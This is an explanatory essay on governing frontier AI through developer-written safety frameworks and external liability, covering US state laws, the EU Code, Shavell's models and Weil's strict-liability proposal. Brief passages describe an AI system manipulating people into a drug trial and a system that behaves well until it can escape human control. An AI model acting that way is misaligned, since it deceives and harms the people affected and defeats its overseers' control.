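# Letting AI developers set their own risk thresholds under external liability

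## What it means for a firm to write its own risk criteria

Large frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, publish safety frameworks. A safety framework states which dangers the company tests for, when a model becomes too dangerous to release without extra protection, and what protection the company will then add. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework. Developers wrote the first frameworks voluntarily in 2023. Since then, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require them, and the European Union has built a code of practice around them. The Washington think tank CSIS, in *Toward a Federal Framework*, sees signs of a consensus on this way of regulating frontier models. All four jurisdictions let developers decide when a model becomes too dangerous, and rely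 on legal consequences for harm, broken commitments and false statements to keep developers honest in that decision.

In a simplified case, a developer's framework names one dangerous capability: giving expert-level help to someone who wants to make a biological weapon. The developer promises to add stronger filters and tighter security before releasing any model with that capability. When a new model is ready, the developer's staff ask it several hundred questions about virology and laboratory technique and compare its answers with those of specialists. The model does well on theory but badly on troubleshooting experiments. Senior managers read the results, conclude that the model falls short of expert level, and release it with the usual safeguards. A formal conclusion like this about whether a model has crossed a threshold is called a determination.

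The company in this example made four decisions. It set the limit when it wrote "expert-level help" into the framework. It chose the measurement, a question set with specialists for comparison. It judged that good theory with poor troubleshooting fell below the limit, and it decided the consequence, an ordinary release. Someone outside the company could make any of these decisions. A legislature could write the limit into a statute, a government laboratory could design or run the test, an independent auditor could judge the scores, and a regulator could hold the power to stop the release.

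Whoever controls one of these decisions can undo another. Suppose a government set the limit at expert-level help but left the measurement to the developer. A written quiz and a supervised trial with novices in a real laboratory might give opposite results for the same model, and the developer would choose which test to use. So debates about who should "set the threshold" are often partly about who chooses the test and interprets the scores.

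### Thresholds of risk and thresholds of capability

An organisation's risk criteria are the rules by which it decides how much risk to accept. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) follows the international risk-management standards and places them at the start of the process. An organisation first sets its scope, objectives and criteria. It then identifies what could go wrong, analyses how likely and severe each event would be, compares the results with the criteria, and reduces the risk until it is acceptable. The order matters because a company that chooses its criteria after seeing the analysis can choose ones it already meets.

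Criteria for a dangerous technology can be written as risk thresholds or capability thresholds. A risk threshold sets a limit on harm, for example "no more than a one-in-a-million chance per year of an accident that kills a thousand people". AI developers mostly use capability thresholds, which set a limit on what a model can do, such as "able to give expert-level help with a biological weapon", as a proxy for the harm it could cause.

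A little arithmetic shows why. Suppose that *N* people a year seriously attempt a biological attack, and that each succeeds with probability *p₀* without a given model and *p₁* with it. The number of extra successful attacks to expect each year is then

*N* × (*p₁* − *p₀*).

In an invented example, attackers make 20 attempts a year, and a model raises their chance of success from 0.1% to 0.6%. The model then adds 0.1 successful attacks a year, or one a decade. But testing the model provides only indirect evidence about the 0.6% figure (*p₁*), and none about the others. The number of people who will try, and how often they would fail anyway, depend on things a software company can't measure, such as terrorist recruitment, access to laboratories and the quality of policing. If the true number of attempts might be anywhere between 2 and 200 a year, the same test result could mean anything from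 one extra attack a century to one a year. A developer that promised to stay under a risk threshold could not check whether it was keeping that promise, though it can at least test a capability before release.

Ziosi and colleagues point out that what a frontier system can do depends on context, on how people prompt it and on the tools they connect to it. A model that fails a capability test may therefore pass it days later with better software around it. A capability threshold also leaves unstated how much harm the company is willing to accept. Two developers can write the same words about expert-level help, and readers of the two documents could not tell if one tolerated a risk a hundred times larger than the other.

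The *p₀* in the formula also depends on a choice of baseline. The risk a model adds beyond that baseline is its marginal risk. This may look large compared with a world without AI, but it shrinks towards zero if the baseline is a world in which competitors have already released similar models, and every competitor's marginal risk shrinks in the same way. Whoever picks the baseline therefore has a good deal of influence over the estimate.

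### Rules about methods, results and plans

Governments let firms set their own safety limits long before large AI models existed. In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) named the practice and classified regulation by the stage of a firm's work at which it intervenes. Technology-based regulation intervenes in operations by specifying equipment or steps. Performance-based regulation intervenes at the output. For example, the regulator might cap workers' exposure to a chemical and let each firm decide how to stay under the cap. Management-based regulation intervenes in planning. The firm must analyse its hazards and write a plan, and usually must follow it, but the regulator does not specify the plan's content or the result.

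For AI, a statute that prescribed a particular filter for biology questions would be technology-based, and one that capped the yearly probability of a mass-casualty event would be performance-based. A duty to write a safety framework and keep to it is management-based, not just a transparency rule, even though publication is a prominent part of it. Coglianese and Lazer treat disclosure rules as an elementary form of management-based regulation when the aim is to change how managers behave, and they reserve the full term for rules that also make firms build plans and procedures on what they find. A duty to comply with one's own framework meets the full definition.

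US food-safety regulation is a close parallel to the AI case. Under rules that the Department of Agriculture issued in 1996, a meat or poultry firm must identify the points in its process where it can control contamination and set its own limit at each one. The firm needs no prior approval for this plan, but inspectors may read the plan and the records and take their own samples. The firm must also meet a public standard for the result, because shipping contaminated food is illegal whatever the plan says. At the other extreme, a Massachusetts law requires firms to write plans for using less of toxic chemicals but does not require them to follow the plans, which are kept confidential.

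Coglianese and Lazer consider when a government should let firms write their own rules by comparing the regulator's costs. These depend on how expensive it is to measure the outputs society cares about, and on how much firms differ from each other and change over time. Where outputs are cheap to measure, performance standards are workable. Where firms are alike and their technology is stable, the regulator can afford to find out which equipment works best and require it. Where firms vary and outputs are hard to measure, both options do badly, and the firm's own knowledge of its hazards is the best resource available. Coglianese and Lazer see a strong theoretical case for management-based rules in this last situation. They also expect such rules to give firms room to experiment, and suggest that firms may obey their own rules more readily because they find them more reasonable than the government's.

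Frontier AI clearly meets the condition about outputs, because the harm is a rare catastrophe and its absence is weak evidence of safety. If the yearly chance of a catastrophe were 1%, a decade would still pass without one about 90% of the time. If the chance were ten times smaller, the figure would be 99%, so waiting ten years wouldn't show which chance was correct. Frontier AI fits the condition about variety less well. Frontier developers are few and build broadly similar products, so a regulator would find less difference between them than between a slaughterhouse and a cannery. The case here rests on change over time, because a safeguard that a legislature prescribed one year might be obsolete by the next.

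The argument has an acknowledged limit. Firms know more than the regulator, but they have no motive of their own to spend money on other people's safety or to reveal what they know. Flexibility brings benefits only if the regulator can make firms take the public goal seriously in their plans and then carry them out. This is awkward in AI because the difficulty of measuring harm justifies the approach but also deprives the regulator of the most obvious way to learn whether the plans work.

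### Kinds of liability

A firm's external liability consists of the legal consequences it faces from outside after harm or a broken duty. These consequences have different triggers.

Under negligence, a firm is liable for harm caused by its failure to take reasonable care. A haulage company that skips brake inspections must pay for a crash that sound brakes would have prevented, but the injured person has to show that the company failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, a firm is liable for the harm it causes however careful it was. American courts have long applied strict liability to blasting with explosives, so a contractor whose blast cracks a neighbour's foundations must pay for the damage even if the crew did everything properly.

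A civil penalty is money that a firm pays to the state for breaking a rule, whether or not anyone got hurt. A developer that misses the legal deadline for reporting a dangerous incident could owe one. A firm can also be liable for misleading statements. If a developer falsely announced that it had run all the tests its framework requires, the state laws on frontier AI would allow a penalty for the statement itself. Securities law can also apply if the statement misled investors.

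A firm-written threshold matters differently under each of these forms of liability. In a negligence case, the developer may use the framework as evidence that it had a careful process, and the victim may use it to show that the developer ignored that process. Under strict liability, the framework has no bearing on whether the developer has to pay, so it helps the developer only by preventing accidents. A penalty for breaking one's own framework depends on what the developer promised, regardless of how dangerous the model is. Two developers might release equally capable models that give meaningful but less than expert help with a weapon. If one had promised to hold back any model that gave meaningful help, and the other only a model that gave expert-level help, only the first has broken the law, which on paper, at least, gives developers a reason to promise less.

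Coglianese and Lazer mention liability only in passing. They accept that it pushes firms towards the public interest, but think it is sometimes too weak to do so alone, and they give pollution as an example.

### What current law requires of a safety framework

California acted first, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed the California Legislature's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) on 29 September 2025. Most of it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025). Its heaviest duties apply to "large frontier developers", those that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. The legislators noted that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily but that not all of them reported consistently or fully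 enough, and the law in effect made the practice mandatory.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original, harsher version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. The amendments, in the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), brought the act closer to California's, though some differences remain (Gluck, 2026, *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*). They also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, leaving $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Illinois followed with the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

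The EU took a different legal route to a similar document. Its AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", and the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describes one way to do so. The Code is voluntary. Providers who don't sign must show compliance by other means and may face closer scrutiny, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU Releases Final Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025).

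| Law | Who sets the threshold | What counts as a breach | Maximum penalty | Date of effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | The developer | Missing or deficient document; false or misleading statement; unreported incident; failure to follow own framework | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 for most provisions |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | The developer | The same four grounds as in California | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | 1 January 2027 |
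| Illinois, SB 315 | The developer | The same four grounds, plus failure to obtain the annual audit | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 |
| EU, AI Act with Code of Practice | The developer, with a written justification | Intentional or negligent infringement of the AI Act | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties from 2 August 2025; enforcement powers from 2 August 2026 |

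The three American statutes share most of their wording. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls them together a de facto national standard, because developers offer the same models everywhere. The GW Regulatory Studies Center says they look like a deliberately coordinated set, in which California provides transparency, New York provides an oversight office and Illinois provides audits. As of early December 2026, only California's duties are binding. New York has opened registration, and its attorney general has created an enforcement unit, as EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported in November.

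The three legislatures defined the size and kind of harm that counts. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from its developer's or user's control. This definition resembles a risk threshold, but it specifies a severity and no probability. The developer decides the rest and must describe how it defines and assesses thresholds for "capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk". None of the statutes sets a minimum for those thresholds. The definition does partly address marginal risk, because it excludes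 information that is publicly accessible in similar form from a source other than a foundation model, so the baseline includes a textbook but not a competitor's chatbot.

The developer may also change the limit. Each state requires it to review its framework yearly and, within 30 days of any material change, to publish the new version with a justification. No official has to approve the change. The developer must therefore comply with whichever version is current, and the check on loosening the limit is public disclosure.

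The EU Code also leaves the limit to the developer but attaches more conditions. Signatories commit to specifying what the European Commission calls "systemic risk acceptance criteria" and using them to decide whether to proceed with a model. They must describe and justify those criteria, divide them into tiers, and estimate when a model will pass the highest tier they have reached. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reads this as leaving the acceptable level of risk to the provider while requiring tiers that are measurable, based on capabilities and set in advance. A provider then cannot quietly adjust its tolerance just before a release. Signatories must also log how and why they changed each version and give the EU's AI Office the unredacted text within five business days. In the American states, by contrast, developers may redact trade secrets and security details from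 what they publish, provided they describe and justify the redactions and keep the full text for five years.

Developers also mostly decide how to measure risk. The state laws require them to describe their approach to assessment, including any use of third parties, and to publish summaries of the results when they release a new model, but the laws don't prescribe any test. The European Code goes somewhat further by calling for methods at or near the state of the art and setting standards for full evaluations in an appendix. The lighter checks that developers run during training are exempt from those standards.

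Illinois is the only one of the three states that requires an outsider to review the developer's judgements. Each year a large developer must hire an auditor in which it has no financial interest, and may not tie the fee to the findings. The auditor sees unredacted material and reports on whether the developer has substantially complied with the act, which includes following its own framework. The report does not have to include an opinion on whether the thresholds are appropriate, so an auditor could in principle certify full compliance with a very permissive framework. California has since taken a different step in the same direction. According to CIO Dive, Newsom signed bills in September 2026 on independent assessment of AI models and a state register of AI auditors.

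The developer decides the consequence, which is whether to release the model. Under the state statutes, only the attorney general can seek penalties in court for the breaches in the table, and nobody can stop a release because a model is too dangerous. New York's oversight office may write further rules on reporting and publication. The European Commission has stronger powers. Since August 2026 it can demand information, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and require a provider to correct a problem or reduce a risk, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The EU has therefore taken part of the fourth decision away from the firm, even though the firm wrote the criteria.

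A breach is harder to define in Europe than under the American statutes. The fines in the EU AI Act's *Article 101* apply to infringements of the Act, and the Code is only a means of showing compliance with it. The European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the Code is adequate for that purpose, and the Commission's *General FAQ* says that enforcement for signatories will focus on whether they adhere to the Code. Yet the Code's opening states that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. A signatory that ignored its framework would therefore invite an investigation but would not automatically have committed an offence, and one that followed a poor framework to the letter would still face some legal risk. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes that a provider can also be fined for giving the AI Office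 incomplete or misleading information.

For a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue, a maximum penalty of 3% of turnover is $300 million, while California's maximum is $1 million per violation. The state laws also excuse a developer's misleading statement if it was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances.

People harmed by a model cannot sue under any of the three state acts. New York and Illinois expressly rule out a private right of action, and California lets only the attorney general seek penalties. All three acts leave existing duties and remedies in place, so a victim can still sue for negligence, or in strict liability where a court is willing to apply it. None of the acts contains a safe harbour, a rule that would protect a developer from such claims if it met stated conditions. A developer that published its own framework and followed it fully could therefore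 still have to justify its risk threshold to a jury.

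## The case for developer-set thresholds backed by liability

The case for letting developers set their own thresholds rests on the incentive that liability creates. A developer that may have to justify its threshold to a jury after a disaster has some reason to choose a careful one beforehand. Coglianese and Lazer warned that firms lack a motive of their own to protect other people, and liability could supply one. If a developer pays for the harm its models cause, a lax threshold costs it money, and no official has to know what the right threshold is.

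In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil argues that frontier developers are far better placed than regulators to balance safety against innovation, because they have inside knowledge of their systems' capabilities and weaknesses. Weil thinks no rules short of a worldwide ban on systems above some level of capability could guarantee safety, since current methods of controlling AI behaviour are imperfect and may not work on stronger systems. Anthropic made a similar argument in 2024 when it opposed SB 1047, a stricter California bill that Newsom later vetoed. In a letter that Weil quotes, the company asked lawmakers to focus "on deterrence rather than pre-harm enforcement".

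The speed of change in AI strengthens the argument, because a court can judge a new kind of harm on its facts after it occurs, while a regulator has to revise its rules beforehand. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, doubt that liability can be the main way to govern AI, but they grant that tort law (the law under which injured people sue for compensation) adapts better in this respect. They also think courts spread across many states are harder for an industry to capture than one central agency.

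### Why a firm that pays would choose well

The economist Steven Shavell (2008), in *Liability for Accidents*, sets out the underlying logic. Let *x* be what a firm spends on care, *p(x)* the chance of an accident, which falls as spending rises, and *h* the harm an accident would do. Society's expected cost is then

*x* + *p(x)* × *h*.

A strictly liable firm pays for its precautions and for all the harm it causes, so the level of spending on precautions that minimises its total cost also minimises society's. A negligence rule can produce the same result. If courts define reasonable care as that level of spending, a firm will spend that much and no more, because doing so frees it from damages.

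In a negligence case, a court must determine the best level of care and what the firm actually did. Under strict liability, it only has to establish the harm and its cause, so no judge would need to decide how well a model may score on virology questions and still be released. Anyone who wants developers to set thresholds because outsiders lack the knowledge to do so therefore has a reason to prefer strict liability.

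### Shavell's comparison of liability and regulation

Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, identified four considerations for deciding when a society should rely on liability and when on safety rules: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether the injurer would face a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

Firms usually know more about their own risks than a regulator does, which favours liability. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983), a companion paper, assumes that the regulator knows the average harm firms might do but can't tell one firm from another. The regulator therefore sets one standard to suit the average firm, so riskier firms take too little care and safer ones take too much. A liable firm adjusts its care to its own risk. This advantage is small when firms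 are alike, as frontier developers broadly are. But an AI regulator knows less than the one in the model, because it doesn't know the average risk either.

Developers may not know the risks of their own models well. Shavell extended the model to firms that underestimate a risk, which under liability choose their precautions based on that mistaken estimate. Van der Merwe and colleagues add that the companies most eager to release models may be those that judge their own models safest, even if irrationally. The threat of damages would restrain those companies least.

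Running costs are harder to compare. Litigation is expensive, and Shavell cites estimates that it consumes a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives. But litigation happens only after harm, while a regulator has to check firms whether or not anything goes wrong. Shavell (2012) showed in a simple model that this gives negligence law a built-in cost advantage over regulation, and that courts should examine conduct in more detail than regulators do. With rare catastrophes the saving could be large, but only because nobody examines the developer's judgement until one has happened.

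### When a liable firm declines a safeguard

Ability to pay and the chance of a lawsuit determine how much of the harm a firm takes into account. In Shavell's model, a firm with assets *y* that faces a suit with probability *q* minimises

*x* + *p(x)* × *q* × min{*h*, *y*},

where min{*h*, *y*} is the smaller of the harm and the firm's assets.

Suppose a safeguard costs $30 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $50 billion harm from 0.2% to 0.1%. It prevents $50 million of expected harm a year, so it is worth having. Under strict liability, four firms would respond as follows.

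| Firm | Expected payment if the harm occurs | Yearly saving from the safeguard | Does it buy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays in full | $50 billion | $50 million | Yes |
| Can pay only $20 billion | $20 billion | $20 million | No |
| Solvent, but expects to escape liability half the time | $25 billion | $25 million | No |
| Can pay only $20 billion and expects to escape half the time | $10 billion | $10 million | No |

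A developer buys this safeguard only if it expects to pay at least $30 billion when the harm occurs. A developer that expects to pay less would also gain by setting its capability threshold so high that its model never triggers the safeguard.

A firm that can't pay in full for the harm it might do is judgment-proof. Shavell notes that firms often cause harm well beyond their assets, and that such firms take too little care and engage in too much risky activity. When firms sometimes escape liability, the usual remedy is to raise damages in proportion, so a firm held liable half the time should pay double. In the example, damages rise to $100 billion, and the safeguard is worth buying only if the firm has at least $60 billion. Raising damages to make up for missing lawsuits can therefore make a solvent firm judgment-proof.

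The state laws classify harm as catastrophic starting at $1 billion of property damage, an amount a large developer could afford to pay. Liability can give a rich company good reason to take care when the possible harm is near that amount, but the incentive weakens as the possible harm grows.

Negligence can do better than strict liability when a firm is close to insolvency, as Ramakrishnan argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Without the safeguard, the firm that can pay only $20 billion faces a 0.2% yearly chance of losing everything, an expected cost of $40 million. Under strict liability, buying the safeguard removes only $20 million of that cost. Under negligence, it removes all $40 million if courts accept the safeguard as reasonable care, because a careful firm owes nothing even when an accident happens. The firm then buys the safeguard, and would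 do so with any assets above $15 billion.

Ramakrishnan's own figures illustrate a limit to this advantage. A developer with $5 billion in assets might cause $200 billion of harm. A basic safety programme costs $10 million and lowers the risk from 2% to 1%, an advanced one costs $50 million and lowers it to 0.5%, and a comprehensive one costs $200 million and lowers it to 0.1%. Ramakrishnan sees a significant incentive under negligence to go beyond the basic programme, whether to the advanced or the comprehensive one. But a developer that stops at the basic programme has an expected loss of at most $60 million, from the programme's $10 million cost and a 1% chance of losing $5 billion. Avoiding that loss could justify paying for the advanced programme but never the comprehensive one, even though the comprehensive programme would prevent $800 million more in expected harm than the advanced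 one. Negligence also creates this incentive only if the court knows which programme counts as reasonable, and the reason for leaving thresholds to developers was that outsiders lack such knowledge.

### Weil's remedy

Weil proposes strict liability for harm from frontier AI because, he argues, developing it is abnormally dangerous, like blasting or keeping a tiger. He considers negligence law too narrow. After a road accident, a court considers whether the driver was speeding or drunk, but not whether the trip was worth the risk to pedestrians. Similarly, a developer that ran the usual tests could escape liability for releasing a model that no existing safeguard made safe.

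Courts may not take this step on their own. Van der Merwe and colleagues say that judges are reluctant to add to the list of abnormally dangerous activities and usually decline to apply the rule to makers of dangerous objects after a sale. A legislature could impose strict liability instead, and the Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) offers model legislation that would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm. The institute, a non-profit concerned with dangers from advanced technology, distrusts the largest AI companies. Strict liability doesn't depend on developers' good faith, so it can appeal to people who distrust them as well as to those who respect their expertise.

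Ramakrishnan disputes Weil's reading of negligence. Courts can find a product too dangerous to sell at all, as Pennsylvania's highest court did in 2014 when it said that a drug company breaches its duty by marketing a drug it knows is too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan also found no lawsuit in which an AI developer had argued that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. Developers have instead argued that they took reasonable precautions. If negligence law covers the decision to release a model, Weil's proposal fills a smaller gap than it first appears to.

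Strict liability could also make thresholds too cautious. Weil replies that if faster AI development is worth its risks, developers and their customers should be willing to pay for the harm. However, some of the benefits go to people who aren't customers. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer that releases a model with strong hacking abilities for anyone to download. The model might help defenders more than attackers, but a strictly liable developer would pay for the harm from attacks and collect nothing from most defenders.

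Geistfeld's *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* raises a separate objection about cost. Many injured people already have health insurance, and a developer's liability insurance would cover some of the same losses. The public would pay for the duplication through higher prices, and could end up worse off even if strict liability made AI somewhat safer. This objection matters most for everyday injuries and less for a rule limited to catastrophes.

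Since strict liability alone can't deter harms too large to pay for, Weil would add punitive damages, which a defendant owes on top of compensation. They would apply when a system does modest harm in a way that reveals a much greater risk. In Weil's example, an AI system is running a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't recruit enough participants honestly, so it manipulates people into taking part, and some suffer terrible side effects. The firm responsible can afford to compensate them. But the system has shown that it will deceive people in ways neither its users nor its makers intended, and a more capable system with the same flaw might do far worse. The court would therefore award punitive damages for that larger risk.

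The method works only if such near misses are common enough. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion and a developer can pay at most $20 billion. If 100 near misses occur for every catastrophe, an award of $10 billion per near miss would cover the expected cost of the risk. If only 10 occur, each award would have to be $100 billion, which the developer couldn't pay. Weil accepts this limit and would consider requiring official approval of models if near misses turned out to be rare.

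Some of the worst dangers may produce few near misses. Weil describes a system that behaves well until it has a chance to escape human control, which would leave courts with no early case to punish. A developer might also learn to prevent small incidents without reducing the larger risk. The court would have to estimate the size and probability of a catastrophe that hasn't happened, the same difficulty that keeps developers from using risk thresholds. Existing law is another obstacle because it reserves punitive damages for outrageous conduct, such as reckless indifference to others.

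Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) also proposes that legislatures require liability insurance for training and deploying advanced AI, and put part of any punitive damages into a safety fund. Insurance could solve the problem in the worked example. If the firm with $20 billion had to insure against the full $50 billion, a premium that matched the risk would be $100 million a year without the safeguard and $50 million with it, so the firm would save $50 million by spending $30 million on the safeguard.

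That result requires an insurer that can tell a 0.2% risk from a 0.1% risk. Shavell explains that insurance weakens a firm's incentive to take care if insurers can't observe how careful it is. Insurers also generally cap what they will pay, and van der Merwe and colleagues doubt that insurers could price such uncertain and extreme risks. Weil and Arnold (2025) told the group advising California on frontier AI policy that insurance is also unlikely to work in place of liability. A working insurance market would also give outsiders a say in the developer's threshold. Regulators would have to estimate the greatest harm a model might do before setting the required cover, and insurers would have to assess the developer's safeguards before setting a price.

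### How published standards shape reasonable care

*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that US courts can already hold developers to voluntary AI standards through negligence law, because those courts judge conduct by what is reasonable and not merely by what is common. The AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the US standards agency NIST, could therefore influence a verdict. Van der Merwe and colleagues say that courts generally treat a departure from an industry's safety standards or best practices as strong evidence of negligence.

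Suppose four of five developers add extra screening once a model can troubleshoot virology experiments. The fifth sets its threshold higher and releases a similar model without the screening. If someone then uses that model in an attack, the victims' lawyers can point to what the other four did. The four published frameworks therefore raise the fifth developer's legal risk without any action by a regulator. Penalties for breaking one's own framework give developers a reason to promise less, and this added legal risk partly offsets it.

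The comparison helps much less if all five are lax. A jury may still find that the whole industry was careless, but it would need expert witnesses, and Ramakrishnan notes that many of the experts outside the companies have professional or financial ties to them. The norms are also new, and the legal scholar Kevin Frazier thinks it premature to rely on existing tort law while they are still forming. Weil (2025), responding to Frazier in *The Case for AI Liability*, objects to a test based on best practice for a different reason, which is that best practice may not make a dangerous model safe. Anthropic's 2024 letter proposed holding a company liable for a catastrophe only if its safety protocol fell short of best practices or relevant standards and this materially contributed to the outcome. Under that rule, a developer could follow the best available methods and release a model that helps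 shut down a city's power grid, without being liable for the damage.

Liability may also discourage developers from looking for danger. A company that tests for a hazard creates a record that can help victims prove what caused their injuries. The record may also show that the company knew of the risk, which can expose it to punitive damages. Ramakrishnan considers this disincentive especially serious in AI because society depends heavily on developers to discover what their models can do. It is a direct problem for developer-set thresholds because a capability threshold protects no one if the developer avoids the test that would show a model has crossed it.

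Strict liability would not remove the problem, because victims would still have to prove causation. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can log how people use it, while one that publishes the model for download leaves victims with less evidence. Publishing the model can therefore reduce the developer's liability, even though it is the riskier form of release. Under a negligence rule, a jury might at least find the decision to publish careless.

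Legislatures could change these incentives. Van der Merwe and colleagues suggest requiring companies to investigate and document risks, and treating that work as evidence of care. Ramakrishnan suggests extra damages for a developer that causes harm without having hired independent investigators, but doubts that any such change to liability law would be enough.

### Main tool or supplement

Van der Merwe and colleagues conclude that tort law should have an "important, albeit subsidiary" role, and that regulation would probably be the better choice if a society could have only one. Their reasons include insolvency and the difficulty of proving a claim. Someone who loses money because an AI system helped a thief steal a bank password may never learn that AI was involved. Election interference may not injure anyone in a way that supports a lawsuit. Cases can take years or decades, and most end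 in settlements that create no new law.

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replied that liability directly addresses the central policy problem of frontier AI, which is that companies will take too many risks if they don't bear the cost of them. Slow courts matter less under Weil's version, because a strictly liable developer can expect to pay without waiting for judges to define reasonable care. Proof is still difficult, however, and Weil accepts that liability can't deal with every harm. Liability also gives developers too little reason to fund safety research that would benefit everyone, including their competitors.

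Ramakrishnan has since moved further towards regulation. In a September 2024 newspaper article, Ramakrishnan argued for building on tort law and said detailed regulation might be premature, because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet emerged. By 2026 Ramakrishnan had concluded that they were emerging. In the 2026 article, Ramakrishnan still defends negligence as the best basis for tort claims, but also calls for laws that make developers investigate and reduce their risks and let independent parties check that they do.

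California has so far adopted developer-set thresholds without the stricter liability that Weil's argument requires. Unlike SB 1047, SB 53 doesn't focus on liability for harm (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025, *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*).

Shavell's model supports combining liability with regulation when firms would pay for much, but not all, of the harm they might do. The regulator sets a minimum standard, which can be lower than it would be without liability, and liability leads the riskier firms to exceed it. For harms it could pay for, a frontier AI developer would then have a financial reason to set a stricter threshold than the law required. In the model, liability adds nothing when firms can pay for only a small fraction of the harm or when victims rarely sue, so the regulator should set the same standard it would set without liability.

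## The case for thresholds set by government

The argument for government thresholds starts from harms far too large for a firm to pay for, which Shavell's model leaves mainly to the regulator. A developer collects the revenue from a release, but other people would bear most of the harm from a catastrophe, so a developer that sets its own threshold has a reason to set a loose one. In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation accepts that developers have the deepest technical expertise and should inform the rules, but objects to letting those who might benefit from weak oversight write them.

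Competition adds to the problem. Suppose two developers would each hold back a dangerous model for three months to build safeguards if the other did too. If only one waits, it loses customers, and attackers can use its rival's model, so the wait protects hardly anyone. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, warn that developers under this pressure will match the weakest limit among them. The developers partly agree. Anthropic calls safety a collective action problem, and Google DeepMind writes in its framework that its measures protect society only if all relevant organisations offer similar protection. A common legal minimum would make waiting less of a disadvantage, because the rival would have to wait too.

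Differences between frameworks also make them hard to audit. Developers describe dangerous capabilities in different words and often measure them with private tests, so even an auditor like those Illinois requires may not be able to tell whether one developer's limit is stricter than another's. A company can then release models faster or more widely than its competitors while claiming similar commitments.

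### Numerical limits in other industries

Behrens and Özcan compared the nuclear, food, pharmaceutical and aviation industries in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* and found that government agencies commonly define the acceptable level of risk, which companies must then show they meet. Some of these limits are explicit probabilities. The British figures below come from *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), a policy document by Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE). Behrens and Özcan report the American figures, which come from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

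| Regulator | Event | Highest acceptable probability |
|---|---|---|
| HSE | Death of a worker from a hazard at work | 1 in 1,000 per year |
| HSE | Death of a member of the public from an industrial hazard | 1 in 10,000 per year |
| HSE | Accident at a major industrial site that kills 50 or more people | 1 in 5,000 per year |
| NRC | Damage to a reactor's core | 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year |
| NRC | Large release of radioactive material | 1 in 1,000,000 per reactor-year |
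| FAA | Failure of a critical aircraft system | 1 in 1,000,000,000 per flight hour |

The HSE based its limits largely on risks that people already accepted. Its limit for workers, a one in 1,000 chance of death per year, was roughly the risk in the most dangerous occupations, such as deep-sea fishing. It made the limit for the public ten times stricter, which was close to the risk of dying on British roads in the 1980s. Below one in a million a year, it generally doesn't press for further precautions. Between these levels, a firm must keep reducing the risk until the next precaution would cost grossly more than it is worth. A firm that meets the limit must therefore still justify its precautions.

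The NRC also started from a comparison, deciding in 1986 that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to a nearby resident's risk of accidental death. About 1 in 2,000 Americans died in accidents each year, so this allowed an annual risk of about 1 in 2 million. The probabilities of core damage and of a large release are easier to calculate than the risk of death, and limits on them stand in for limits on harm, much as capability thresholds do in AI.

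Aviation regulators based their threshold on the accident record. Airliners had suffered roughly one serious accident per million flight hours, and about a tenth of those came from faults in aircraft systems, so one per 10 million hours was a reasonable ceiling for all system faults together. The regulators then assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic faults and divided the ceiling among them, which gives one per billion flight hours for each.

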